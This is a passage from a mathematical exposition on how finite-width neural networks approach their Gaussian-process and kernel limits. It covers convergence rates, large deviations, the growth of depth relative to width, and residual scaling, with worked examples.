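*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) proves that finite networks with one hidden layer stay close to this limit, even for training times that grow polynomially with the width. The proof assumes that $\phi$ and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU.

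It would be wrong to conclude that every infinitely wide network has a frozen kernel. A kernel is deterministic if all random initialisations give the same matrix, which can still change as training proceeds. A network with $n$ linear hidden units and one input, $x=1$, shows how. Let $u_j$ be the weight into unit $j$ and $v_j$ the weight out of it, all initially standard normal, and define the output with a factor of $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$:

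$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n v_ju_j,\qquad K=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n u_j^2,\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n v_j^2.$$

Train on the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ by gradient descent in continuous time, with a learning rate of $n$ to compensate for the smaller output. The three averages then obey a closed system of equations:

$$\dot f=(y-f)(K+M),\qquad\dot K=\dot M=2f(y-f).$$

In the limit, the weak law of large numbers gives the starting values $f=0$ and $K=M=1$. The equations then give $K=\sqrt{1+f^2}$ throughout training, so the kernel $K$ equals $\sqrt{1+y^2}$ when the network has fitted the target $y$. It rises from 1 to 1.41 for $y=1$, and to 2.24 for $y=2$. The kernel is deterministic throughout training and depends on the target.

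With the usual factor of $1/\sqrt n$ and a learning rate of 1, the same calculation gives a change in $K$ of about $(y^2-f_0^2)/2n$, where $f_0$ is the initial output. For $y=1$ and 1,000 units, this is typically below 0.001. $K$ varies randomly between initialisations by about 0.045, so training barely affects the kernel by comparison.

The $1/n$ factor is the mean-field scaling, and µP extends the idea to deep networks. In the example, the initial output is zero in the limit instead of Gaussian, so a network with a moving kernel is outside the scope of Theorem F.6 and does not contradict it. Pleiss and Cunningham acknowledge that their findings do not apply to such infinite-width constructions.

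*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that the predictions of infinitely wide networks can still be derived when the networks learn features. It covers Bayesian networks and networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay. In both cases the trained network is still a kernel predictor, but its kernel depends on the training data. On benchmark datasets, these adapted kernels had lower test loss than the fixed kernels of the lazy regime.

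*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) studies a case that Aitchison considered impossible for infinite Bayesian networks. Under mean-field scaling, the source task changes the kernels of an infinitely wide network, so the network can transfer what it learned to the next task. But average accuracy across tasks was often highest at an intermediate strength of feature learning.

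## How close a network of finite width comes

A real hidden layer has a fixed number of channels, usually hundreds or thousands, so the limit theorems are only useful if the errors at such widths are small. When every hidden layer has width $n$, the kernel of a single random network typically differs from $K^L_\infty$ by order $1/\sqrt n$. Under mild conditions, the average kernel over many networks is within order $1/n$ of $K^L_\infty$. The distribution of the outputs can also be within order $1/n$ of its Gaussian limit. Large errors, such as a kernel twice the size of its limit, become exponentially unlikely as $n$ grows, provided that $\phi$ grows at most linearly.

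### Scatter and bias of the kernel

With one hidden layer, the mean of the kernel equals its limit at every width. A bias can appear from the second layer onwards, because the map $\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A$ is curved and the kernel it acts on is random. Let $f(K)$ be one entry of $(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K)$. Expanding it around $K^1_\infty$ gives

$$\mathbb E\,f(K^1)\approx f(K^1_\infty)+\frac12\sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial K_a\,\partial K_b}\operatorname{Cov}(K^1_a,K^1_b),$$

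where $a$ and $b$ run over the entries of the kernel. The first-order term is missing because $K^1$ has the right mean, and the covariances are of order $1/n$, so the bias is too. (The expansion requires finite moments, which rules out $\phi(x)=e^x$.) For ReLU without biases, the diagonal entries pass through $\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A$ unchanged, so only the off-diagonal entries have a bias.

For the toy inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and two ReLU layers of width $n$, the off-diagonal entry of $K^2$ tends to 0.247 as $n$ grows. To leading order, its mean is $0.14/n$ below this limit and its standard deviation is $0.82/\sqrt n$. At width 100 the bias is 0.0014 and the standard deviation is 0.082, so we would have to average about 13,000 networks for the bias to reach two standard errors.

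Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, calculated the $1/n$ correction to the mean kernel for arbitrary inputs, using a bookkeeping method from particle physics. At the fourth layer of networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the corrected prediction closely followed averages over a million random networks for widths of about 20 and above. They also proved that the mean of the neural tangent kernel has no finite-width correction on the diagonal for ReLU and other scale-invariant nonlinearities.

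### Estimating a kernel from finite networks

Novak and colleagues measured the error for a practical reason. A convolutional network with global average pooling needs kernel entries for every pair of pixels. For 6,000 images of $8\times8$ pixels there are about 150 billion of these, although the final kernel has only 36 million entries. They therefore estimated the limiting kernel by drawing $M$ random networks of width $n$ and averaging their kernels. If one network's kernel entry has variance $v/n$ and bias $b/n$, the mean squared error of the average is

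$$\frac{v}{Mn}+\frac{b^2}{n^2}.$$

As long as the first term dominates, the error depends only on the product $Mn$. Many narrow networks are then as accurate as a few wide ones with the same $Mn$, and they need less memory.

The experiment used networks with three hidden layers and the error function as nonlinearity, on 2,000 training and 4,000 validation images from CIFAR-10, shrunk to $8\times8$ pixels. Both $n$ and $M$ varied over the powers of two from 1 to 1,024. The error was the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the estimated and exact kernels, divided by the sum of the squared entries of the exact kernel. For pooled convolutional networks, the estimate with $n=M=1{,}024$ was used in place of the exact kernel, which required too much computation.

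The error was nearly constant wherever $Mn$ was constant. Novak and colleagues had no formula for the bias but concluded that it was small compared with the random scatter. The toy entry, with $v=0.67$ and $b=-0.14$, suggests why, since its bias term becomes the larger one only when $M$ exceeds about $33n$. With at most 1,024 networks, this requires a width of about 30 or less. Convergence was slower in networks with shared weights, which have fewer independent random parameters.

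Validation accuracy also improved with $Mn$, except in a band where the estimated kernel was ill-conditioned. In a fully connected network, the estimate is a sum of $Mn$ matrices of rank one, so with 2,000 training images it is singular whenever $Mn<2{,}000$. When $Mn$ is close to 2,000, the estimate's smallest eigenvalues are close to zero. The Gaussian process prediction multiplies by the inverse of this matrix, which magnifies errors along the corresponding eigenvectors, so predictions can be poor even when each entry of the kernel is accurate.

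Individual networks can also have errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ during training. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) reports the error of the outputs, rather than the kernel, over the first 15 training iterations, measured against the average output of the largest networks. Throughout these iterations, the error at a fixed depth of 12,288 layers decreased with width at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$.

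### Why the outputs can be closer than the kernel

To say how close the outputs are to Gaussian, we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$\mathcal W_p(X,Y)=\inf\big(\mathbb E\,\|X'-Y'\|^p\big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings, that is, all ways of generating $X'$ and $Y'$ together so that $X'$ is distributed as $X$ and $Y'$ as $Y$. Any particular coupling gives an upper bound.

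Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, and rescale its output to have variance 1. Given the kernel, the output is $\sqrt V\,g$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian and $V$ has mean 1 and variance $r=5/n$. The obvious coupling pairs $\sqrt V\,g$ with $g$ itself. Since $\sqrt V-1$ is about half of $V-1$, the root mean square difference is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\,(\sqrt V-1)^2}\approx\frac{\sqrt r}{2}=\frac{1.12}{\sqrt n}.$$

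This coupling compares each network's conditional distribution with the limit separately. The output's overall distribution is a mixture of these Gaussians, some too wide and some too narrow, and their errors cancel to first order. The characteristic function shows the cancellation:

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-s^2V/2}=e^{-s^2/2}\Big(1+\frac{r}{8}\,s^4+\dots\Big).$$

There is no term of order $\sqrt r$, because $V-1$ has mean zero. To leading order, the cheapest coupling pairs $g$ with $g+\tfrac r8(g^3-3g)$, which moves values in the tails outwards and values near zero inwards. Its cost is

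$$\mathcal W_2\approx\frac{\sqrt6}{8}\,r=\frac{1.53}{n}.$$

At width 100 this is 0.015, compared with 0.11 for the obvious coupling. In other networks the mean of $V$ may also be biased, but a bias of order $1/n$ does not change the rate. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, describe such departures from Gaussianity as interactions added to a free field theory.

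The cancellation relies on output weights that are Gaussian, or at least not skewed. Suppose that, before scaling, each output weight is 2 with probability $1/5$ and $-1/2$ with probability $4/5$, which gives mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU activations are never negative, so the skewness of the weights carries over to the output, which has skewness of about $3.4/\sqrt n$. The Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W_2$ is then about $0.80/\sqrt n$. A general theorem for non-Gaussian weights therefore cannot improve on the rate $n^{-1/2}$ that Celli proves for one input.

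### Proven rates

Wiederhold and colleagues surveyed the known bounds in October 2026. One of them, by Basteri and Trevisan in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks* (2024), covers any depth and any finite set of inputs. For one hidden layer without output biases, it reads

$$\mathcal W_2\le\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\,\big\|\sigma_w^2\,\phi(u)\phi(u)^\top-\Sigma\big\|^2}{\lambda_+(\Sigma)}},$$

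where $u\sim\mathcal N(0,\mathcal A(K^0))$, $\Sigma$ is the limiting covariance of the outputs, $\lambda_+$ is its smallest positive eigenvalue, and the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. The proof compares the random conditional covariance with its limit, as the obvious coupling does, so it has the same rate. For ReLU with one input and output variance 1, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{5/n}$. At width 100 this is 0.22, almost fifteen times the true distance.

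Later results use the cancellation. Trevisan (2023) reached the rate $1/n$ for finite sets of inputs with an invertible limiting kernel, as did Celli and Peccati (2025) in *Entropic Bounds for Conditionally Gaussian Vectors and Applications to Neural Networks*. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), proved a lower bound of order $1/n$ for a single input, so no better rate is possible in general. For several inputs, they bounded the convex distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same convex set.

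Rates for whole random functions tend to be slower or require stronger assumptions. Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm gave such a rate in *Non-Asymptotic Approximations of Neural Networks by Gaussian Processes* (2021). The table is based mainly on the survey and gives rates for Gaussian weights unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Distance | Nonlinearity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
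| Basteri and Trevisan | Any number | Finite set | $\mathcal W_2$ | Lipschitz | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Trevisan | Any number | Finite set, invertible kernel | $\mathcal W_p$ | Lipschitz | $n^{-1}$ |
| Celli and Peccati | Any number | Finite set, invertible kernel | $\mathcal W_2$ | Continuously differentiable or piecewise linear | $n^{-1}$ |
| Favaro and colleagues | Any number | Finite set, invertible kernel | Convex | Polynomial growth | $n^{-1/2}$ |
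| Celli, general weights | Any number | One | $\mathcal W_1$, total variation | Lipschitz | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Eldan and colleagues | One | Whole sphere | $\mathcal W_1$, largest error | Polynomial | $n^{-1/6}$ |
| Favaro and colleagues | Any number | Whole ball | $\mathcal W_2$, including derivatives | Smooth | $n^{-1/8}$ |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | One | Any compact set | $\mathcal W_2$, largest error | Polynomial | $n^{-1/2}$ |

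For networks that reuse their weights, Agazzi and colleagues prove the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for the outputs as well as for the kernel.

Wiederhold and colleagues avoid the slower rates because polynomial nonlinearities make the problem finite-dimensional. If $\phi$ is a polynomial of degree $r$, a network with one hidden layer is a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in its input, and so is a random function drawn from the limit. On a box, the largest value of such a function is at most a constant times its root mean square value. The average error on a fine grid therefore bounds the error across the whole box, up to a constant, and this average stays of order $n^{-1/2}$ however fine the grid becomes. The argument does not cover ReLU networks, which can have arbitrarily many kinks.

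### Singular and nearly singular kernels

A singular limiting covariance means that some combination of the outputs has zero variance in the limit. Wiederhold and colleagues give $n^{-1/2}$ as the best known rate for this case. But with one hidden layer and a fixed set of inputs, we can often reduce it to the invertible case. If $a^\top\Sigma\,a=0$ and there are no output biases, then $a^\top\phi(u)=0$ with probability one. Every hidden unit satisfies this relation, so the outputs of a finite network do too. We can therefore drop redundant inputs until the remaining covariance is invertible, apply a $1/n$ bound to the outputs at the remaining inputs, and recover the other outputs as fixed linear combinations of these.

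A finite network can be further from its Gaussian limit when the kernel is nearly singular. Let $\phi$ be the step function, and take two inputs at an angle of $\pi/100$, or 1.8 degrees. A hidden unit responds differently to the two inputs with probability 0.01. In a layer of 100 units, there is a 37 per cent chance that none does, in which case the network gives both inputs the same output. In the Gaussian limit, the two outputs are equal with probability zero. Pairs of equal outputs form a line, which is a convex set, so the convex distance is at least about 0.37 at width 100. At width 1,000, the chance of equal outputs falls to about 1 in 23,000.

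The Wasserstein distance is less sensitive to this failure because the outputs are close together. With weight variance 2/width, each output has a standard deviation of about 1, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.14. Small eigenvalues can still make the constants in Wasserstein bounds large. The Basteri–Trevisan bound has the smallest positive eigenvalue in the denominator, and adding inputs can make that eigenvalue smaller.

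### The probability of a large error

Chebyshev's inequality and the normal approximation are both poor guides to rare events, so we turn to a large deviation principle. In the informal version that Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026) give in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, a random quantity $X_n$ satisfies the principle with speed $n$ and rate function $I$ if

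$$\Pr(X_n\in B)\approx\exp\Big(-n\inf_{x\in B}I(x)\Big).$$

The rate function at $x$ measures how unlikely $X_n$ is to be near $x$, and its smallest value on $B$ determines the exponential rate at which $\Pr(X_n\in B)$ decays. The precise statement bounds the limit of $\tfrac1n\log\Pr(X_n\in B)$ from above for closed sets and from below for open ones. Factors such as $n^2$ or $1/\sqrt n$ in the probability disappear in this limit.

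For an average of $n$ independent copies of a variable $X$, Cramér's theorem gives

$$I(x)=\sup_t\big\{tx-\log\mathbb E\,e^{tX}\big\},$$

as long as $\mathbb E\,e^{tX}$ is finite for $t$ near zero. This covers one layer with the kernel below it fixed. For the whole network, Bassetti and colleagues use the fact that the kernels form a Markov chain. Conditional probabilities multiply along the chain, so the costs add up. If layer $l$ has about $\alpha_ln$ channels, their Theorem 3.3 gives the rate function

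$$I(q_1,\dots,q_L)=\sum_{l=1}^L\alpha_l\,I_l(q_l\mid q_{l-1}),\qquad q_0=K^0,$$

where $I_l(q\mid p)$ is the single-layer cost of a kernel $q$ above a kernel $p$. To find the cost of an unusual last kernel, minimise the sum over all the kernels in between.

Vogel had already stated a principle for fully connected networks, including those with ReLU, on finite sets of inputs. Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch proved one for whole random functions, under growth conditions that exclude ReLU. Macci and colleagues found and repaired a gap in Vogel's argument. Their theorem covers every Lipschitz nonlinearity and treats the outputs as functions on any compact set of inputs.

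The decay is exponential only if $\phi$ grows at most linearly. For example, with $\phi(x)=x^2$, a single channel can raise the average of $\phi(u)^2=u^4$ by $\delta$ if $u^4\ge\delta n$, and the probability of this falls only like $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for some $c>0$.

### Spreading a deviation over layers

A linear network has a rate function simple enough to calculate by hand. Let $\phi(u)=u$, with weight variance 1/width, no biases and one input with $K^0=1$. Every limiting kernel is then 1. Given $K^{l-1}=p$, the next kernel is $p$ times the average of $n$ squared standard Gaussians. Since $\mathbb E\,e^{tpg^2}=(1-2tp)^{-1/2}$, Cramér's theorem gives

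$$I(q\mid p)=\frac12\Big(\frac qp-1-\log\frac qp\Big).$$

With one hidden layer, the cost of reaching $q$ is $(q-1-\log q)/2$. With two layers of equal width, we minimise over the first kernel $p$:

$$\min_p\frac12\Big(p+\frac qp-2-\log q\Big)=\sqrt q-1-\frac{\log q}{2},$$

where the minimum is at $p=\sqrt q$. The cheapest way to double the last kernel is for each layer to multiply it by 1.41. The table gives the cost of doubling for linear and ReLU networks, with the exponential factor $e^{-nI}$ at width 100.

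| Network | Cost of doubling the last kernel | Exponential factor at $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one hidden layer | 0.153 | 2 in ten million |
| Linear, two hidden layers | 0.068 | 1 in a thousand |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.065 | 2 in a thousand |
| ReLU, two hidden layers | 0.028 | 6 in a hundred |

For the linear networks, the actual probability that the kernel at least doubles is about 1 in 85 million with one layer and 1 in 12,000 with two. Both probabilities are less than a tenth of the factors above because the large deviation principle leaves out other terms. It still correctly predicts that the kernel is far more likely to at least double with two layers than with one.

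The normal approximation is much worse in this range. Near $q=1$, the one-layer rate function is close to $(q-1)^2/4$, which matches a Gaussian of variance $2/n$. At $q=2$, this approximation would give 0.25 instead of 0.153, and hence a factor of about 1 in 70 billion.

If the layers have different widths, the narrower layers contribute more of the deviation. In the most likely way for the deviation to occur, layer $l$ multiplies the kernel by a factor $a_l$ such that $\alpha_l(a_l-1)$ is the same for every layer. With widths 100 and 400, the first layer multiplies the kernel by 1.70 and the second by 1.18, and the exponential factor is about 1 in 77,000. Macci and colleagues also allow some layers to grow faster than $n$. At speed $n$, the rate function is infinite for any deviation in such a layer, so the other layers must produce the whole deviation.

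The same trade-off explains very large outputs. For the linear network with one hidden layer, the cost of an output of size $z\sqrt n$ is

$$\min_q\Big\{\frac{z^2}{2q}+\frac{q-1-\log q}{2}\Big\}.$$

The first term measures how unlikely a large draw is from a Gaussian with variance $q$, and the second measures how unlikely the kernel is to rise to $q$. At $z=1$ the minimum is 0.377, at $q=1.62$, compared with 0.5 if the kernel were fixed. At width 100, $z=1$ corresponds to an output ten standard deviations from zero. The exponential factor in the probability of such an output is about 200,000 times as large as the Gaussian one, because the most likely way to get that output involves an unusually large kernel.

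### Rare kernels after seeing data

Bassetti and colleagues show in Proposition 3.5 that conditioning on a fixed dataset leaves the rate function unchanged, as Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch had found for fully connected networks. Conditioning only multiplies each kernel's prior probability by a bounded likelihood that doesn't depend on the width, so the likelihood's logarithm divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

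In the linear network with one input, suppose the target is 3 and the noise variance is 0.1. The target's Gaussian density, with variance $K^L+0.1$, is about 0.006 when $K^L=1$ and 0.032 when $K^L=2$. The data therefore make a doubled kernel about five times as likely as before. At width 100 with one hidden layer, this raises the exponential factor from 2 in ten million to about 1 in a million. At width 1,000, the data still contribute a factor of five, but the prior factor is $e^{-153}$. Bassetti and colleagues interpret the unchanged rate as another sign of the "laziness" of the infinite-width limit.

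## When depth or the number of inputs grows with width

The limit theorems assume that the depth $L$ and the number of inputs $P$ stay fixed as the hidden layers widen. Real networks can have a hundred layers, and a training set often has more examples than any layer has channels. If $L$ grows in proportion to the width, the last kernel stays random. If $P$ grows in proportion to the width, every entry of the kernel still converges, but the eigenvalues do not approach those of the limiting kernel.

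### A log-normal kernel

In a ReLU network with one input, $K^L$ is $k=K^0(x,x)$ multiplied by $L$ independent random factors, one per layer. With width $n$ throughout, each factor $a$ has mean 1 and variance $5/n$. To see how the product behaves, take logarithms:

$$\log a\approx(a-1)-\tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

The logarithm therefore has mean about $-5/(2n)$ and variance about $5/n$. One layer's contribution is negligible, but if $L/n\to t$, the means and variances add up over $tn$ layers to something finite. By the central limit theorem,

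$$\log\frac{K^L}{k}\;\to\;\mathcal N\Big(-\frac{5t}2,\;5t\Big)$$

in distribution, so $K^L$ has a log-normal limit. (A layer with no active units would make the logarithm infinite, but the chance of one is at most $tn\,2^{-n}$.)

| $L/n$ | Median of $K^L$ as a share of its mean | Chance that $K^L$ exceeds its mean | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 36% | 0.65 |
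| 0.5 | 0.29 | 21% | 11 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 13% | 147 |

The second row describes a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units. The mean of $K^L$ is $k$ at every depth, but as the network gets deeper, that mean comes mostly from a smaller and smaller fraction of draws, those with very large kernels.

Li, Nica and Roy (2023), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, derive the same limit and note that $\sum_l 1/n_l$ replaces $L/n$ when the widths differ. So for ReLU with one input, as depth and width both grow, the kernel becomes deterministic if and only if the sum of the inverse widths goes to zero, which can fail to happen even when the smallest width goes to infinity.

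A network of any depth can satisfy the condition if its later layers are made wider. Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, give layer $l$ a width of $l^2m$ and prove that the neural tangent kernel then concentrates around its limit as $m$ grows. Under this rule, the inverse widths sum to at most $1.65/m$ at any depth. With $m=1{,}000$, the relative variance of $K^L$ never exceeds 0.009, but the hundredth layer needs ten million units. Terjék and González-Sánchez argue that the tangent kernel requires quadratic growth. For $K^L$ on a single input, slower growth such as $l^{1.5}m$ is enough, because the inverse widths still have a finite sum.

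The ratio $L/n$ also matters for nonlinearities other than ReLU. Hanin (2023) calls it the effective depth in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*. He proves that, for a class of nonlinearities that includes tanh and with suitably tuned weights, the fluctuations of a single unit, the dependence between units, and the variance of the gradients all grow like $L/n$.

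Orthogonal weight matrices reduce this randomness. For ReLU, the 5 in the variance $5t$ is the sum of 2, from the random length of the pre-activation vector, and 3, from how the squared length divides between positive and negative coordinates. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, which removes the 2, so the variance of the logarithm of $K^L$ falls to $3t$. The reduction is larger for smooth, bounded nonlinearities such as tanh and sine. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) find in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that orthogonal weights suppress the whole leading term of order $L/n$ at the critical initialisation, where pre-activations shrink slowly with depth and the network is nearly linear.

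The outputs inherit the randomness of the kernel. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, sampled a unit in a ReLU network of width 100 about 17 million times at each of several depths, and the Gaussian approximation got steadily worse from layer 2 to layer 8. They correct it with the excess kurtosis $\kappa=3\big[(1+5/n)^L-1\big]$, which gives the density

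$$\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big[1+\frac{\kappa}{24}\,(x^4-6x^2+3)\Big]$$

for an output of variance 1. At fixed depth, the total variation error falls from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. The correction cannot survive proportional growth, however. The polynomial has a minimum of $-6$, so the density becomes negative near $x=\pm1.7$ once $\kappa$ exceeds 4. This happens when $L/n$ is above 0.17, or at 18 layers for width 100.

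### The order of depth and width

The limit of $K^L$ now depends on how depth and width grow:

- If the width goes to infinity first, $K^L\to k$ at every depth, and the limit is still $k$ when the depth follows.
- If the depth goes to infinity first, at fixed width, $K^L\to0$. Each layer has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of being entirely inactive, so sooner or later one will be. At width 1,000 this takes an absurd number of layers, but the median has already fallen below 1 per cent of $k$ after about 1,850.
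- If both grow with $L/n\to t>0$, the limit is log-normal.

So we can treat a very deep network as an infinitely wide one with more layers only when $L/n$ is small. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that practical networks normally have small depth-to-width ratios, and they study networks whose width grows much faster than their depth.

Depth is a problem even then, because a plain ReLU network gradually loses the distinction between inputs. In the infinite-width recursion, a small angle $\theta$ between two inputs' activation vectors becomes about $\theta-\theta^2/(3\pi)$ in the next layer, so after $l$ layers it is close to $3\pi/l$. Two orthogonal inputs are about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers. The collapse is faster at finite width. Li, Nica and Roy attribute this to noise that fades as the correlation approaches 1, so once a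 random step brings two inputs close together, later steps are too small to separate them.

St-Arnaud and colleagues show that in infinitely wide networks trained in the lazy regime, the prediction at a new input stops depending on the data as depth goes to infinity. They avoid this by making depth and training time depend on the size of the dataset.

### A differential equation for several inputs

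The log-normal limit arises because each layer changes $K^l(x,x)$ only slightly. With two inputs, plain ReLU changes their correlation by a fixed amount per layer, so after $tn$ layers the correlation has reached 1 for every $t>0$ instead of changing gradually with $t$.

Li, Nica and Roy obtain one by "shaping" the nonlinearity, or making it more linear as the network grows. They give it slope $1+c_+/\sqrt n$ for positive arguments and $1+c_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones, and rescale the weights to preserve the mean square. The bend in the function is of size $1/\sqrt n$ and affects the expected correlation only through its square, so each layer shifts the expected correlation by order $1/n$. Each layer also adds noise with variance of order $1/n$. Over $tn$ layers, both effects add up to a finite amount.

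The result is a stochastic differential equation, a rule that builds a random path from small predictable steps and small random ones. Let $V_t$ be the limit of the kernel at layer $tn$, and let $\rho_{pq}$ be the correlation of inputs $p$ and $q$ under it. Then

$$dV_{pq}=\nu(\rho_{pq})\sqrt{V_{pp}V_{qq}}\;dt+dM_{pq},\qquad\nu(\rho)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big),$$

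where the random steps have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(dM_{pq},dM_{rs})=\big(V_{pr}V_{qs}+V_{ps}V_{qr}\big)\,dt.$$

The nonlinearity enters only through $\nu$, which pulls inputs together, so the random part is the same as in a linear network. On the diagonal, $\nu(1)=0$ and the variance is $2V_{pp}^2\,dt$, so with one input the logarithm of the kernel has variance $2t$, compared with $5t$ for plain ReLU. Shaping therefore reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it, and the network's outputs are still a Gaussian mixture.

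For two inputs, the equation reduces to one for the correlation alone, in which $B_t$ is Brownian motion:

$$d\rho=\Big[\nu(\rho)-\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\Big]dt+(1-\rho^2)\,dB_t.$$

Li, Nica and Roy compared this with 8,192 random networks of 150 layers and 150 units per layer, so that $t=1$. The slopes were 1 and about 0.92, and the two inputs started with correlation 0.3. At that correlation, $\nu$ is 0.09, the other drift term is $-0.14$ and the noise coefficient is 0.91, so chance matters more than either drift. The equation closely matched the simulated distribution, but an infinite-width calculation, which keeps only $\nu$, did not.

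The exponent in $1/\sqrt n$ is critical. If the slopes approach 1 more slowly than this, the correlation still jumps to 1, and if they approach it faster, the limit is the same as for a linear network.

For smooth nonlinearities, Li, Nica and Roy use $s\,\phi(u/s)$ with $s$ proportional to $\sqrt n$, where $\phi(0)=0$ and $\phi'(0)=1$. The diagonal of the kernel can then become infinite at a finite $t$, and it has a positive chance of doing so exactly when

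$$\tfrac34\,\phi''(0)^2+\phi'''(0)>0.$$

Tanh is safe, since its second derivative at zero is 0 and its third is $-2$. For softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, safety depends on the point $x_0$ at which the function is centred. The paper gives the condition $x_0\ge\log\frac54$, but this contains an arithmetic slip. The derivatives are $\phi''(0)=1/(1+e^{x_0})$ and $\phi'''(0)=(1-e^{x_0})/(1+e^{x_0})^2$, which gives

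$$\tfrac34\,\phi''(0)^2+\phi'''(0)=\frac{\tfrac74-e^{x_0}}{(1+e^{x_0})^2},$$

so the threshold is $\log\frac74\approx0.56$. The shift of 0.41 that earlier researchers had found by numerical search, and that the paper classes as stable, is in fact slightly on the unstable side.

### Why scaled residual networks behave better

A residual network adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. Hayou (2023), in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, studies networks of the form

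$$Y_l=Y_{l-1}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\,W_l\,\phi(Y_{l-1}),$$

where $\phi$ is ReLU and the weights have variance $1/n$. He says that the width and depth limits commute if the kernel converges in mean square whenever $\min(n,L)\to\infty$, at any relative speed.

A short calculation with one input shows why they do. Let $q_l=\|Y_l\|^2/n$. The average of $\phi(Y_{l-1})^2$ is about $q_{l-1}/2$, so the new term in the sum has variance $q_{l-1}/(2L)$ per coordinate. Therefore

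$$\mathbb E[q_l\mid Y_{l-1}]\approx q_{l-1}\Big(1+\frac1{2L}\Big),\qquad\operatorname{Var}[q_l\mid Y_{l-1}]\approx\frac{2q_{l-1}^2}{nL}.$$

The $L$ in each layer's variance cancels when the $L$ layers are added up, leaving a total relative variance of about $2/n$. At width 1,000, this gives a standard deviation of 4.5 per cent at any large depth, compared with 80 per cent in a plain ReLU network with 100 layers. The mean grows by a factor of $\left(1+\frac{1}{2L}\right)^L$, which tends to $\sqrt e\approx1.65$ as $L$ increases.

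Hayou proves that for any two inputs the root mean square error of the kernel is at most a constant times

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1L.$$

An earlier proof by Hayou and Greg Yang had $1/\sqrt L$ as the second term. It took the depth to infinity first, which leaves a stochastic equation to approximate. Taking the width to infinity first removes the randomness, so the remaining error comes from approximating an ordinary differential equation in $L$ steps. That equation gives two initially orthogonal inputs a correlation of only 0.14 at the end of the network, so the residual network keeps its inputs distinct as well as keeping its kernel deterministic.

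The limits also commute under other scalings if the squares of the branch factors have a bounded sum and no small group of layers dominates, or if the factors settle to a fixed sequence with a finite sum of squares. They commute with a factor of $1/L$ too, but only because the hidden layers have no effect on the limiting kernel. They do not commute if each layer contributes a fixed share, as in $Y_l=\beta Y_{l-1}+\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,W_l\phi(Y_{l-1})$ with constant $\beta<1$ and a shaped ReLU. Each layer then adds noise of order $1/n$ rather than $1/(nL)$, and the kernel stays random when $L$ is proportional to $n$.

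Hayou describes the failure for plain networks as one of "covariance/correlation", but for unshaped ReLU only the covariance depends on whether the width grows first or in proportion to the depth. The correlation tends to 1 in both cases.

### Accurate entries, inaccurate eigenvalues

When the depth is fixed and $P$ grows, the kernel is a growing $P\times P$ matrix, so we have to decide what it means for it to be close to its limit. Entrywise convergence means that the largest error in any entry goes to zero. Convergence in operator norm is a stronger condition, which requires the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error matrix $K^L-K^L_\infty$ to go to zero. The operator norm of the error bounds how far each eigenvalue of $K^L$ can be from the corresponding eigenvalue of $K^L_\infty$.

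The operator norm of a $P\times P$ error matrix can be up to $P$ times the size of its largest entry. If every entry of a $100\times100$ error matrix is 0.01, its operator norm is 1. If the entries have independent random signs, the norm is about 0.2, because most of the errors cancel. With $P$ fixed, the factor doesn't affect convergence, which is why the earlier theorems could treat one entry at a time.

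A linear layer shows what happens when $P$ grows. Let $\phi(u)=u$, with weight variance 1/width, no biases, one hidden layer of width $n$ and orthogonal inputs scaled so that $K^0$ is the identity. The limiting kernel is then also the identity, and

$$K^1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nu_iu_i^\top,\qquad u_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I_P).$$

Each diagonal entry has variance $2/n$ and each off-diagonal entry has variance $1/n$. For 1,000 inputs and 4,000 units, the standard deviations are 0.022 and 0.016, so every entry is nearly right.

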